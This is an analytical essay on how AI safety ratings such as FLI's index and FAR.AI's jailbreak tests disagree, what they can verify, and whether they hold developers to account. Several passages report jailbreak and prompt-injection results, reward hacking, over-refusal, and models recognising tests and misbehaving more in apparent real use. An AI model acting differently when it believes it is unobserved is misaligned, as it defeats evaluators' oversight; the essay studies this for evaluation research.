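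Safety results can vary a lot among Google's models. In Gray Swan's December results, as Fakti.bg reports them, two Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate of reward hacking. These are different models on different tests, but they show that a buyer needs results for individual models. A company that wants an agent to write and test software should care which Gemini model it gets, and FLI's C doesn't help it choose because the grade covers Google as a whole.

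The same was true of OpenAI in 2025, when it and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, however, cooperated with little resistance when asked to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. A single grade for OpenAI would have been too low for o3 or too high for GPT-4o.

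### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG rating agencies by sorting their indicators into a common set of categories. They then divided the disagreement into three parts, which Berg (2022), in *ESG Measurement and Impact*, explains as follows:

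- scope: which attributes a rater includes
- measurement: how it measures each attribute
- weight: how it combines the results

Berg and colleagues found that 56% of the disagreement among ESG rating agencies came from measuring the same attributes differently, 38% from covering different attributes and only 6% from weighting them differently.

The gap between Google DeepMind and the leaders differs between the two ratings mostly because the ratings cover different things. FAR.AI's rating covers only resistance to attack. FLI's evidence includes two tests that deal with it directly: HarmBench, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, and Agent Red Teaming, one of the six in the Center for AI Safety's set. If reviewers weighted all nine Current Harms indicators equally, and each benchmark's tests counted equally within it, these two would make up about 0.7% of a company's overall grade. On Agent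 Red Teaming alone, where lower is better, OpenAI scored 41.5, Anthropic 44.5, Google DeepMind 68.0 and xAI 90.1. These scores resemble FAR.AI's result much more closely than FLI's overall grades do.

The Gray Swan contrast is also about scope, because reward hacking and resistance to prompt injection are different attributes. But it adds a complication that ESG ratings mostly avoid, since ESG agencies grade the same companies. Two AI raters can each publish a figure for "Google" after testing different models, and a difference between those figures is not a disagreement.

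Meta's rank above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud depends on how FLI weights the domains. But FLI would have to more than double one domain's weight to change the order, which suggests why weights might matter so little in ESG ratings.

The clearest example of a difference in measurement is in FLI's own evidence, which includes a Center for AI Safety test of whether models refuse hazardous, expert-level questions about virology. Grok 4.3 scored 43.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0, where lower is better, which suggests that GPT-5.5 answered far more of the questions. FAR.AI got the opposite result when it tested the same two versions on biology, finding ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on GPT-5.5.

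Both results could be correct. The virology questions are also useful for legitimate research, so OpenAI may have decided that its model should answer many of them. FAR.AI used jailbreaks to disguise requests that have little or no legitimate use. But a rater that wanted one indicator for biological misuse could choose either test, and its choice would determine which model ranked higher.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco found a similar problem with two tests of the same 15 models. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and attacks over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. With several messages, the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, but the rates for three of Amazon's Nova models fell. The falls are odd because an attacker allowed several messages could stop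 after one. The two tests probably used different attacks or requests, so the number of messages may not be the only reason the models' order changed.

*Aggregate Confusion* also describes a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores in specific categories. This could affect FLI's panel. Anthropic has the highest letter grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. It may deserve these grades, but reviewers who already admired the company might have graded it generously in every domain. FAR.AI's rating is less exposed to this effect because a model marks each answer against fixed criteria. If FLI published its reviewers' individual grades, outsiders could check whether a company's grades in different domains are more alike when they come from the same reviewer than when they come from different reviewers.

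The 56%, 38% and 6% figures come from ESG ratings and may not hold for AI safety ratings. A similar calculation for AI safety would need several raters to score the same developers on matching categories, but FLI and FAR.AI have only four developers in common.

### Do safety tests agree with each other?

If tests of model safety all measured one underlying quality, they should rank models in much the same way. FLI's grading sheets list scores for eight models on four benchmarks, which allows a small check of this. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the scores for each pair of benchmarks. A value of 1 means both benchmarks put the models in the same order from safest to least safe, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

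| Pair of benchmarks | All eight models | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| AIR-Bench and Center for AI Safety | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| HELM Safety and Center for AI Safety | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| TrustLLM and Center for AI Safety | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| HELM Safety and TrustLLM | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| AIR-Bench and TrustLLM | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The benchmarks agree to some extent, but much of the agreement comes from Mistral ranking last on all four. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some of the score differences behind the rankings are also tiny. On TrustLLM, five of the eight models scored either 0.57 or 0.58.

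HELM Safety and AIR-Bench agree least, although both are part of Stanford's HELM project. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 is a large part of the reason, since it came first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety. AIR-Bench rewards models for refusing harmful requests, while HELM Safety includes XSTest, which also penalises them for refusing harmless ones. GLM scored only 0.46 on XSTest. Excessive caution could explain part of this pattern but not all of it, because GLM also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests that an overcautious model should refuse.

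Missing results can change the order too. Alibaba's Qwen has a slightly better average than Google's Gemini in the Center for AI Safety's set (56.3 versus 57.7, where lower is better), but it has no score for Agent Red Teaming. On the five tests with scores for both models, Gemini has the better average, 55.6 versus 56.3.

A company's openness predicted its benchmark scores about as well as another benchmark did. The rank correlations between FLI's letter grades for Information Sharing and the four benchmarks range from 0.38 (AIR-Bench) to 0.78 (the Center for AI Safety's set). This supports using disclosure as a rough proxy for safety, but only weakly, because the pattern could come from a few large American companies that are good at both.

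General capability seems to be a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies gives an R² of 0.097 between the two, which means that models' scores on capability benchmarks account for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to investment in engineering. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to misuse.

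Other kinds of safety could depend more on capability. FLI's grading sheet recommends the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks because their scores correlate weakly with general capability, so a company can't pass off a smarter model as a safer one. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether safety has improved in step with capability, partly because evaluation is fragmented.

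### Different things, or bad measurement?

Two ratings may disagree because they measure different things or because at least one is inaccurate. If they are noisy measures of the same thing, averaging them cancels out some of the noise. If they measure different things, the average isn't useful, and a buyer is better off using the rating that fits their concern.

Repeating the ratings would help to tell these cases apart. A rating's reliability is how closely it correlates with itself when the rater does it again. Noise lowers the correlation between two ratings, and a standard formula corrects for this:

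corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two ratings have a correlation of 0.5. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.56, so the ratings mostly measure different things. If each has a reliability of only 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.83, and most of the apparent disagreement is noise.

FLI could estimate how reliable its grades are by giving the same grading sheets to a second panel. FAR.AI could split its 1,000 random attacks into two halves and compare the results. At the rates it found, each half would contain about 31 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 9 for Gemini, so Gemini would almost certainly score better in both halves.

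Repeating a test won't reveal a mistake that the rater makes every time, such as using a judge that keeps missing successful attacks. Finding such a mistake requires a second rater to test the same attribute on the same model version with a different method. If the two raters disagree, at least one is measuring badly or the attribute needs a narrower definition, as "refuses dangerous biology requests" probably does.

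For FLI and FAR.AI, the first reading is more plausible. Resistance to attack is such a small part of FLI's grade that the two grades could differ widely even if both were accurate, though this doesn't show that either is. FAR.AI's results therefore give little reason to doubt FLI's grade for Google DeepMind, and that grade offers little reassurance about Gemini's safeguards.

Raters don't all need to use the same method just because their grades disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain a real signal despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The same risks apply to AI safety, where developers can train a model to do well on a known test.

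The best way to tell which rating is right would be to compare both with later outcomes. Credit ratings can be checked this way because borrowers either repay or default. ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, and Berg (2025), in a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, concludes that they will keep diverging for this reason. FLI's overall grade has the same problem, since no single event could show that a company deserved a C+ instead of a B-.

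FAR.AI's rating is easier to check because other people also try to break the same models, some of them for money. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Both rewards are well above $14,200. Frequent wins by outsiders would suggest that the safeguards are weaker than FAR.AI's zeros imply, while it would support FAR.AI's ranking if nobody won despite serious attempts. But both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, so a rater can't count on learning what they found.

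## What can a rating verify about the model people use?

FLI has to assume that companies describe their safety practices truthfully, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Companies also choose what to disclose, so when one discloses little, FLI finds it hard to tell whether its practices are bad or it just hasn't described good ones.

A rater that runs its own tests can see how a model answers. But it tests one version, through one kind of account, over a few days or weeks, and people may use the product for a year afterwards.

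### Seven claims a reader might want checked

The table shows how much each kind of evidence can verify. Inside access means access to a company's records, staff and unreleased models, which today's raters almost never have.

| Claim | Public documents | First-party probes | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a safety policy | Settle it, if the policy is public | Nothing | Any unpublished policy |
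| Staff follow the policy | Occasional clues from journalists, courts or whistleblowers | Only promises about how a model behaves | Decision records and interviews |
| This version refuses these requests | Figures from the developer or another tester | Settle it for the requests and attacks tried | Also how the model behaves without its filters |
| Today's product refuses them too | Little, unless the developer logs every change | Settle it for one type of account on the day of the test | Whether the product matches the version tested |
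| The model's weights are secure | The company's description, and any known theft | Nothing | The controls, and the results of trying to break in |
| The company monitors its own use of the model | The company's description | Nothing | Logs, alerts, and how staff responded to them |
| Harm is rare in use | Known incidents, which give a minimum | How easily a user could get harmful help | Usage records and abuse reports |

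Public documents can settle only the first claim. They can't settle the second because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they describe the safeguards a developer intended, which may differ from the ones it operates. For example, if a policy requires two executives to approve every release and one always signs without reading, outsiders will find out only if somebody complains.

FLI looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, in place of evidence on how secure the weights are. This is a poor substitute, because a company could carefully measure how well its model attacks other people's computers and still keep the model on a badly protected server.

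Even inside access leaves some doubt about whether a model's weights are secure, because a better-funded thief might succeed where specialists tried to steal them and failed. Monitoring is easier to check. An auditor can make a forbidden request on the company's internal system and see whether anyone notices.

The last claim is the hardest, because the amount of harm depends on three things:

harmful outcomes = attempts × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that lead to harm

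The number of successful misuses depends on how many attempts people make and how often safeguards fail. A rater's tests estimate only the failure rate. If safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts a year will produce about one success and ten million will produce about 10,000. The developer can estimate the number of attempts from its logs. OpenAI, for example, regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, but it can only count the misuse it noticed.

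Developers often can't see what users do with a model's answers. FLI's report recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. An auditor with full access to Anthropic might have learned no more. FLI thinks it probably understates the harm AI does by relying on benchmarks and documented incidents, because some harms, such as self-harm linked to chatbots, are hard to count or to attribute to a company.

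### From the tested model to the product

The Future of Life Institute's survey and grading sheets sometimes record whether a developer tested the version it released. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer ran its final rounds of safety tests on the released version. Raters want this assurance, but it relies on the developer's word and applies only until the next update.

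Updates can be hard for outsiders to detect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without changing its name. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said that its pre-launch tests had looked good. While the update was live, a rating from the previous month would have described a different model from the one in ChatGPT.

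A system prompt can change how a product behaves even if the model stays the same. In May 2025 Grok's bot on the social network X began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. A rater testing the same model through xAI's API, without that prompt, would probably not have seen this behaviour. FLI gives credit to companies that publish their system prompts. Raters can then repeat a test with the published prompt, but only the company can confirm that its product uses that prompt.

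Filters and permissions also vary between accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A result from an ordinary account therefore doesn't show what a registered security firm can get. If a developer bans accounts that send many dangerous requests but exempts the rater, the rater will find the system easier to attack than a criminal would. A rater that opens a new account after every ban will get a more realistic result, but only for criminals who would do the same.

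Developers could make old results easier to check by keeping a tested version available after they replace it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders need such stable access to repeat a test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even then, models vary from run to run, and small differences in prompts or settings can alter a result.

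The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once people are using it. A rater can therefore keep the file and test exactly the same model years later. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, will show whether a customer has an identical copy.

But customers can change their copies of a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can remove its safety controls or fine-tune it for specific tasks. Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3, and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. That gave defenders some time, but Z.ai couldn't enforce any safeguard on the copies people downloaded afterwards. A rating of GLM-5.3 as released may be accurate and still be little help in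 judging a version that somebody has retrained to answer everything.

### Filters count for closed models but not for open ones

Artificial Analysis tests closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without any, so a blocked request raises a closed model's score.

In its comparison of open and closed models, the cloud vendor Ubicloud leaves out any prompt that the provider blocked before it reached the model, and reports those prompts separately.

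The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a rater sends 100 harmful requests to a closed model. The developer's filter blocks the 60 most blatant, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. Without the filter, the model would also have refused 57 of those 60.

| How the rater treats the filter | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Blocked requests count as refusals | 90% |
| Rater leaves blocked requests out | 75% |
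| Filter switched off | 87% |

The first score describes the deployed system and the third describes the model. The second is too low as a score for the model, because the filter removed the requests the model would have refused most easily. Ubicloud's method therefore tends to favour models without filters. An outsider usually can't get the third score for a closed model, since only the developer can switch the filter off.

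If an open-weight model scores 80% on the same requests, Artificial Analysis' method puts it ten points behind the closed one. Seven of those points come from how the two models behave, and the other three come from the filter. The seven-point difference matters most to a hospital that plans to run the open model behind its own filter.

The ten-point gap probably understates the difference in risk from criminals. A criminal who can run the open model without a filter can also retrain it to stop refusing, so its 80% applies only to attackers who don't retrain it. The closed model's 90% holds up better, at least while its weights stay secret. Neither figure describes Z.ai's own chat service or any other hosted version of an open model, which may have filters that the test left out.

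### Which model is behind an endpoint?

A company that hosts someone else's model may alter it to save money, for example by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, show how an outsider can detect this from the answers alone. They treat it as a two-sample problem, in which a statistician asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. In outline, the tester does the following:

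1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Send the same prompts to the endpoint, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the sets many times, and measure again after each shuffle. If the real sets differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones, the endpoint is probably serving something else.

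The measure in step 3 is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. One simple way to compare two answers is to count the positions where they match.

Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer, and the trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. Two of its answers then match 58% of the time. If the endpoint answers "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60%, two of its answers match 52% of the time, and one answer from each source matches 46% of the time. MMD² is then 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If the endpoint were serving the same model, all three rates would be 58% and MMD² would be zero, apart from chance variation.

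With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, or about a three-in-four chance of catching a typical alteration. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. Even if the test wrongly flagged one faithful endpoint in twenty, that would account for only one or two of the eleven.

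A mismatch doesn't mean that the endpoint is less safe, because the host may have added a watermark or changed the model in a way that doesn't affect refusals. A match can also mislead, because a filter that acts only on dangerous requests won't change answers to ordinary prompts. A safety rater should therefore include some of its own harmful requests in the comparison.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. They can compare its current answers with those they collected during the original test to find out whether the system has changed since then, but the comparison won't show whether the developer was serving the model described in its system card during that test.

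A host that wants to avoid detection can also swap the model only some of the time. If it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the difference between the two sets of answers is a tenth of what a full swap would produce. MMD² is a squared measure, so it shrinks to a hundredth, and the tester needs far more answers to detect the swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods against tricks like this and found that those relying only on text had serious limits.

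Log probabilities, which some endpoints return, work better. They show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning with only one fragment of output per request, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, developers have a reason to withhold log probabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that people can use them to work out a model's size and other details of its design.

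Cheap monitoring would still improve safety ratings, because a rater could check each endpoint every week and mark a grade as out of date when the answers change, without repeating the whole safety test.

### Models that recognise a test

A rater can test the right system and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models and people both found tests of agents easier to spot than tests in ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had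 become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. If a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, a rater will measure a 2% rate of misbehaviour when the rate in use could be 10%.

A rater can rewrite a test to look more like ordinary work and see whether the result changes. An unchanged result is some reassurance, although the model may have recognised both versions as tests. A more direct check requires access to the model's internals, which outside raters don't get through an ordinary endpoint. When Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

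### Developers that tune for a leaderboard

Developers can also prepare a model for a particular test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper.

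Choosing the best of 27 scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. A new test of the chosen version would remove this advantage, but not any advantage the developer gained by training the model to please the people who vote on that site.

Arena ranks models by popularity, not safety, but FLI used its rankings to help choose which companies to grade. Safety leaderboards give developers the same opportunity if they can run the test privately as often as they like.

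In a more recent case, Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2 roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the model on its own contamination-free software engineering benchmark. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse there than Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capability close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

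Tests of GLM-5.2's hacking skills also gave conflicting results. Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading American models. AISI found that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion, and reported that the model solved none of the challenges in two suites of long, multi-step tasks, though it often got through the early stages.

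Tuning the model for well-known benchmarks would likely produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that Z.ai did so. The tests cover different skills, and Z.ai's claim applied to models using similar amounts of text, which other testers may not have matched.

### When a refusal hides the answer

SaferAI, the nonprofit that grades companies' safety frameworks, has also run its own tests on GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* summarises the results. SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark on it.

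Claude's refusals are reassuring about whether an ordinary user can get help with a cyberattack, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. SaferAI's comparison of the two models' hacking skills must therefore rest partly on other evidence, or on the tasks Claude did attempt.

When a model refuses some tasks, the rater can publish a range for its ability, as with other missing results. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 10 and refuses 60, its ability lies between 30% and 90%. Counting refusals as failures would give 30% and make the model look harmless. A later jailbreak that only removed the refusals could then appear to have made the model much more capable.

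GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology questions or offensive cyber tasks. Answering every biology question isn't obviously wrong, since dual-use biology has legitimate uses by definition, but helping with every offensive cyber task is harder to defend. SaferAI sent its tasks through Z.ai's own endpoint, so any filters there failed to stop them. Irregular ran its own copy of the model, so the two testers examined different systems under the same name, and only SaferAI's result is evidence about Z.ai's hosted service.

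Charnock and colleagues give the same warning about tests of commercially available models in general. Safeguards can hide how capable a model is, and request limits can leave a tester with too few results to draw a statistical conclusion. The remedy is for the developer to supply a version trained only to be helpful, with its filters switched off. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists forms of access outside evaluators might need, including access to versions with the fewest safety measures, to a model's internal activity, and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

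A complete rating would report how capable the model is without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. Raters can often test the safeguards through an ordinary account, but they usually need the developer's help to measure what a closed model with strong safeguards could do without them.

### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

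| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
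| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As above, and that the company has not materially deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit could confirm how a model behaves without its filters. Checking whether staff follow a policy, or whether anyone monitors internal use, would need something closer to AAL-2, with governance records and staff interviews. Until AAL-4 is possible, even auditors must trust some of what a company shows them, so an audit would reduce FLI's problem but not eliminate it.

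Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale of three levels for the access evaluators receive when testing dangerous capabilities. The assurance levels instead describe how much evaluators can conclude. At the lowest access level, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, with little information about the model. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. At the highest level, evaluators can examine all of the internals and fine-tune the model themselves.

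How much a rater can verify also depends on how long it has to test the model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that allow more than 20 working days, enough to design tests for a particular model and repeat any that go wrong. Longer testing takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

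Developers' main objection is security. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as reading rooms on company premises and accounts that expire automatically. That seems plausible for documents but less certain for a version of a model without safeguards, since a single leak could do lasting damage.

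The supply of qualified auditors is another limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. It presents outside assessment as a complement to developers' own, for use where appropriate, and it has an interest in leaving that choice to its members. Some of those who want more auditing have interests too, since the contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work from it.

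How auditors are paid may be the hardest problem. If the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, a lenient auditor gets more work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors to get a favourable verdict. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, so they evidently don't think those rules are enough.

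An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would reserve deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, add a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor endpoints continuously.

Readers outside the company would often see only a summary, because the full report could contain trade secrets or details of weaknesses. They would have to trust the auditor, much as they now have to trust the developer. The auditor could still state publicly which version it examined, whether the filters were on, and which changes would invalidate its conclusions. These details would not reveal anything sensitive, and a rater could use them to check whether the audit still applies to the product on sale.

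## Do ratings hold developers to account?

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A safety rater can ask companies questions, but they don't have to answer. It can pass judgement by giving a grade, but it can't impose consequences, so it depends on other people to act on the grade.

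xAI's behaviour shows how little a rater can do alone. The company answered FLI's survey in 2025 and ignored it in 2026. FLI could only hold this against it in the grades. xAI's grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D, but so did that of Z.ai (from a C-), which had answered.

### Who might act on a grade?

The Future of Life Institute wants to create reputational pressure by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable. The institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition of its ratings.

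Press coverage has led at least one developer to explain itself. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer, NDTV reports. After Mistral finished last, it defended itself to AFP and Axios.

It is harder to show that reputation changed what a company does. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark claims that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He points out that more than half of the companies took part, and says this shows they care. But a company might answer a survey just to get a better grade, and Tegmark is judging his own organisation's work.

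Buyers could act on a grade by choosing another model. Artificial Analysis says its Safety Index is meant to help them do this, and eWEEK presented FLI's grades to business readers. There seems to be no public evidence that a buyer has switched because of either. A purchasing rule that required a minimum grade would be good evidence, because a developer could see how much business it lost to a bad grade. Buyers are more likely to act on some risks than others. A bank has an obvious reason to avoid a model that attackers can hijack, but it would suffer little of the harm if the same model helped a stranger make a weapon.

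Insurers could penalize poor safety by charging riskier developers higher premiums. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that a market for insuring frontier AI is difficult to create today because insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks. Existing ratings evidently don't provide that basis. An insurer needs to know how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and a grade such as C+ doesn't include either estimate.

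Investors respond to ratings in at least one other market. In 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating mutual funds for sustainability. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman found that investors then withdrew more than $12 billion from the funds with the lowest rating and put more than $24 billion into those with the highest. No comparable study exists for AI safety grades, and moving money between similar funds is much easier than giving up a stake in a fast-growing AI company.

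Staff may have more influence than investors because leading researchers are hard to replace. Some employees already disagree with their employers in public. The Future of Life Institute reports that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI have signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, but that nobody in the three companies' leadership has. A bad grade could help such employees win an argument at work, but there is little evidence that this has happened, apart from Tegmark's remark about internal discussions.

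Developers can face legal consequences whether or not anyone rates their models. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general used New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta as a template, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. OpenAI has to answer the claims in court and could lose. A rating could still serve as evidence in such a case. If a rater had publicly warned a company about a weakness, a plaintiff could argue that the company knew about it.

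### Has there been a race to the top?

In a video accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Tegmark discusses the importance of driving a "race to the top" on safety. If the index is driving one, scores should be rising and the lowest-scoring companies trying to catch up.

FLI graded seven companies in all three editions from July 2025 to July 2026:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
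|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average rose by 0.24 points and then lost most of the gain. The top three companies averaged 0.15 points more in July 2026 than a year earlier. The other four averaged 0.83, compared with 0.82 at the start. Anthropic's score changed little.

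Meta is the best example of a company catching up. Between the last two editions it improved in four of the six domains, though its grade for Current Harms fell from a D+ to a D-. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh.

Participation in the survey hasn't steadily improved either. According to Tegmark, FLI got little response at first. By December 2025 five of the eight companies had answered, which Cumming (2025) called "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. In July 2026 the number was still five, but FLI was grading nine companies, so the share had fallen from 63% to 56%.

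A more direct test is whether companies followed the advice of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In July 2025, FLI listed improvements that it thought companies could make with relatively modest effort. The table compares some of these improvements with what FLI reported a year later.

| Advice in July 2025 | Given to | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related material. xAI had not published one. |
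| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had. |
| Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta had done more testing. Reviewers saw "gaping holes" in xAI's work and little of substance from the other two. |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling superhuman AI | All seven | Reviewers found no explicit strategy, even at the top three. |

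Companies made some progress on the easiest of FLI's requests but almost none on the hardest. Z.ai's inaction is especially hard to excuse because it had already promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to do what FLI was asking.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their promises to pause development, which is the clearest evidence against a race to the top. FLI's reviewers complained that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet all four companies got a better grade for Safety Frameworks in July 2026 than in July 2025. Anthropic rose from a C to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Meta from a D+ to a C-.

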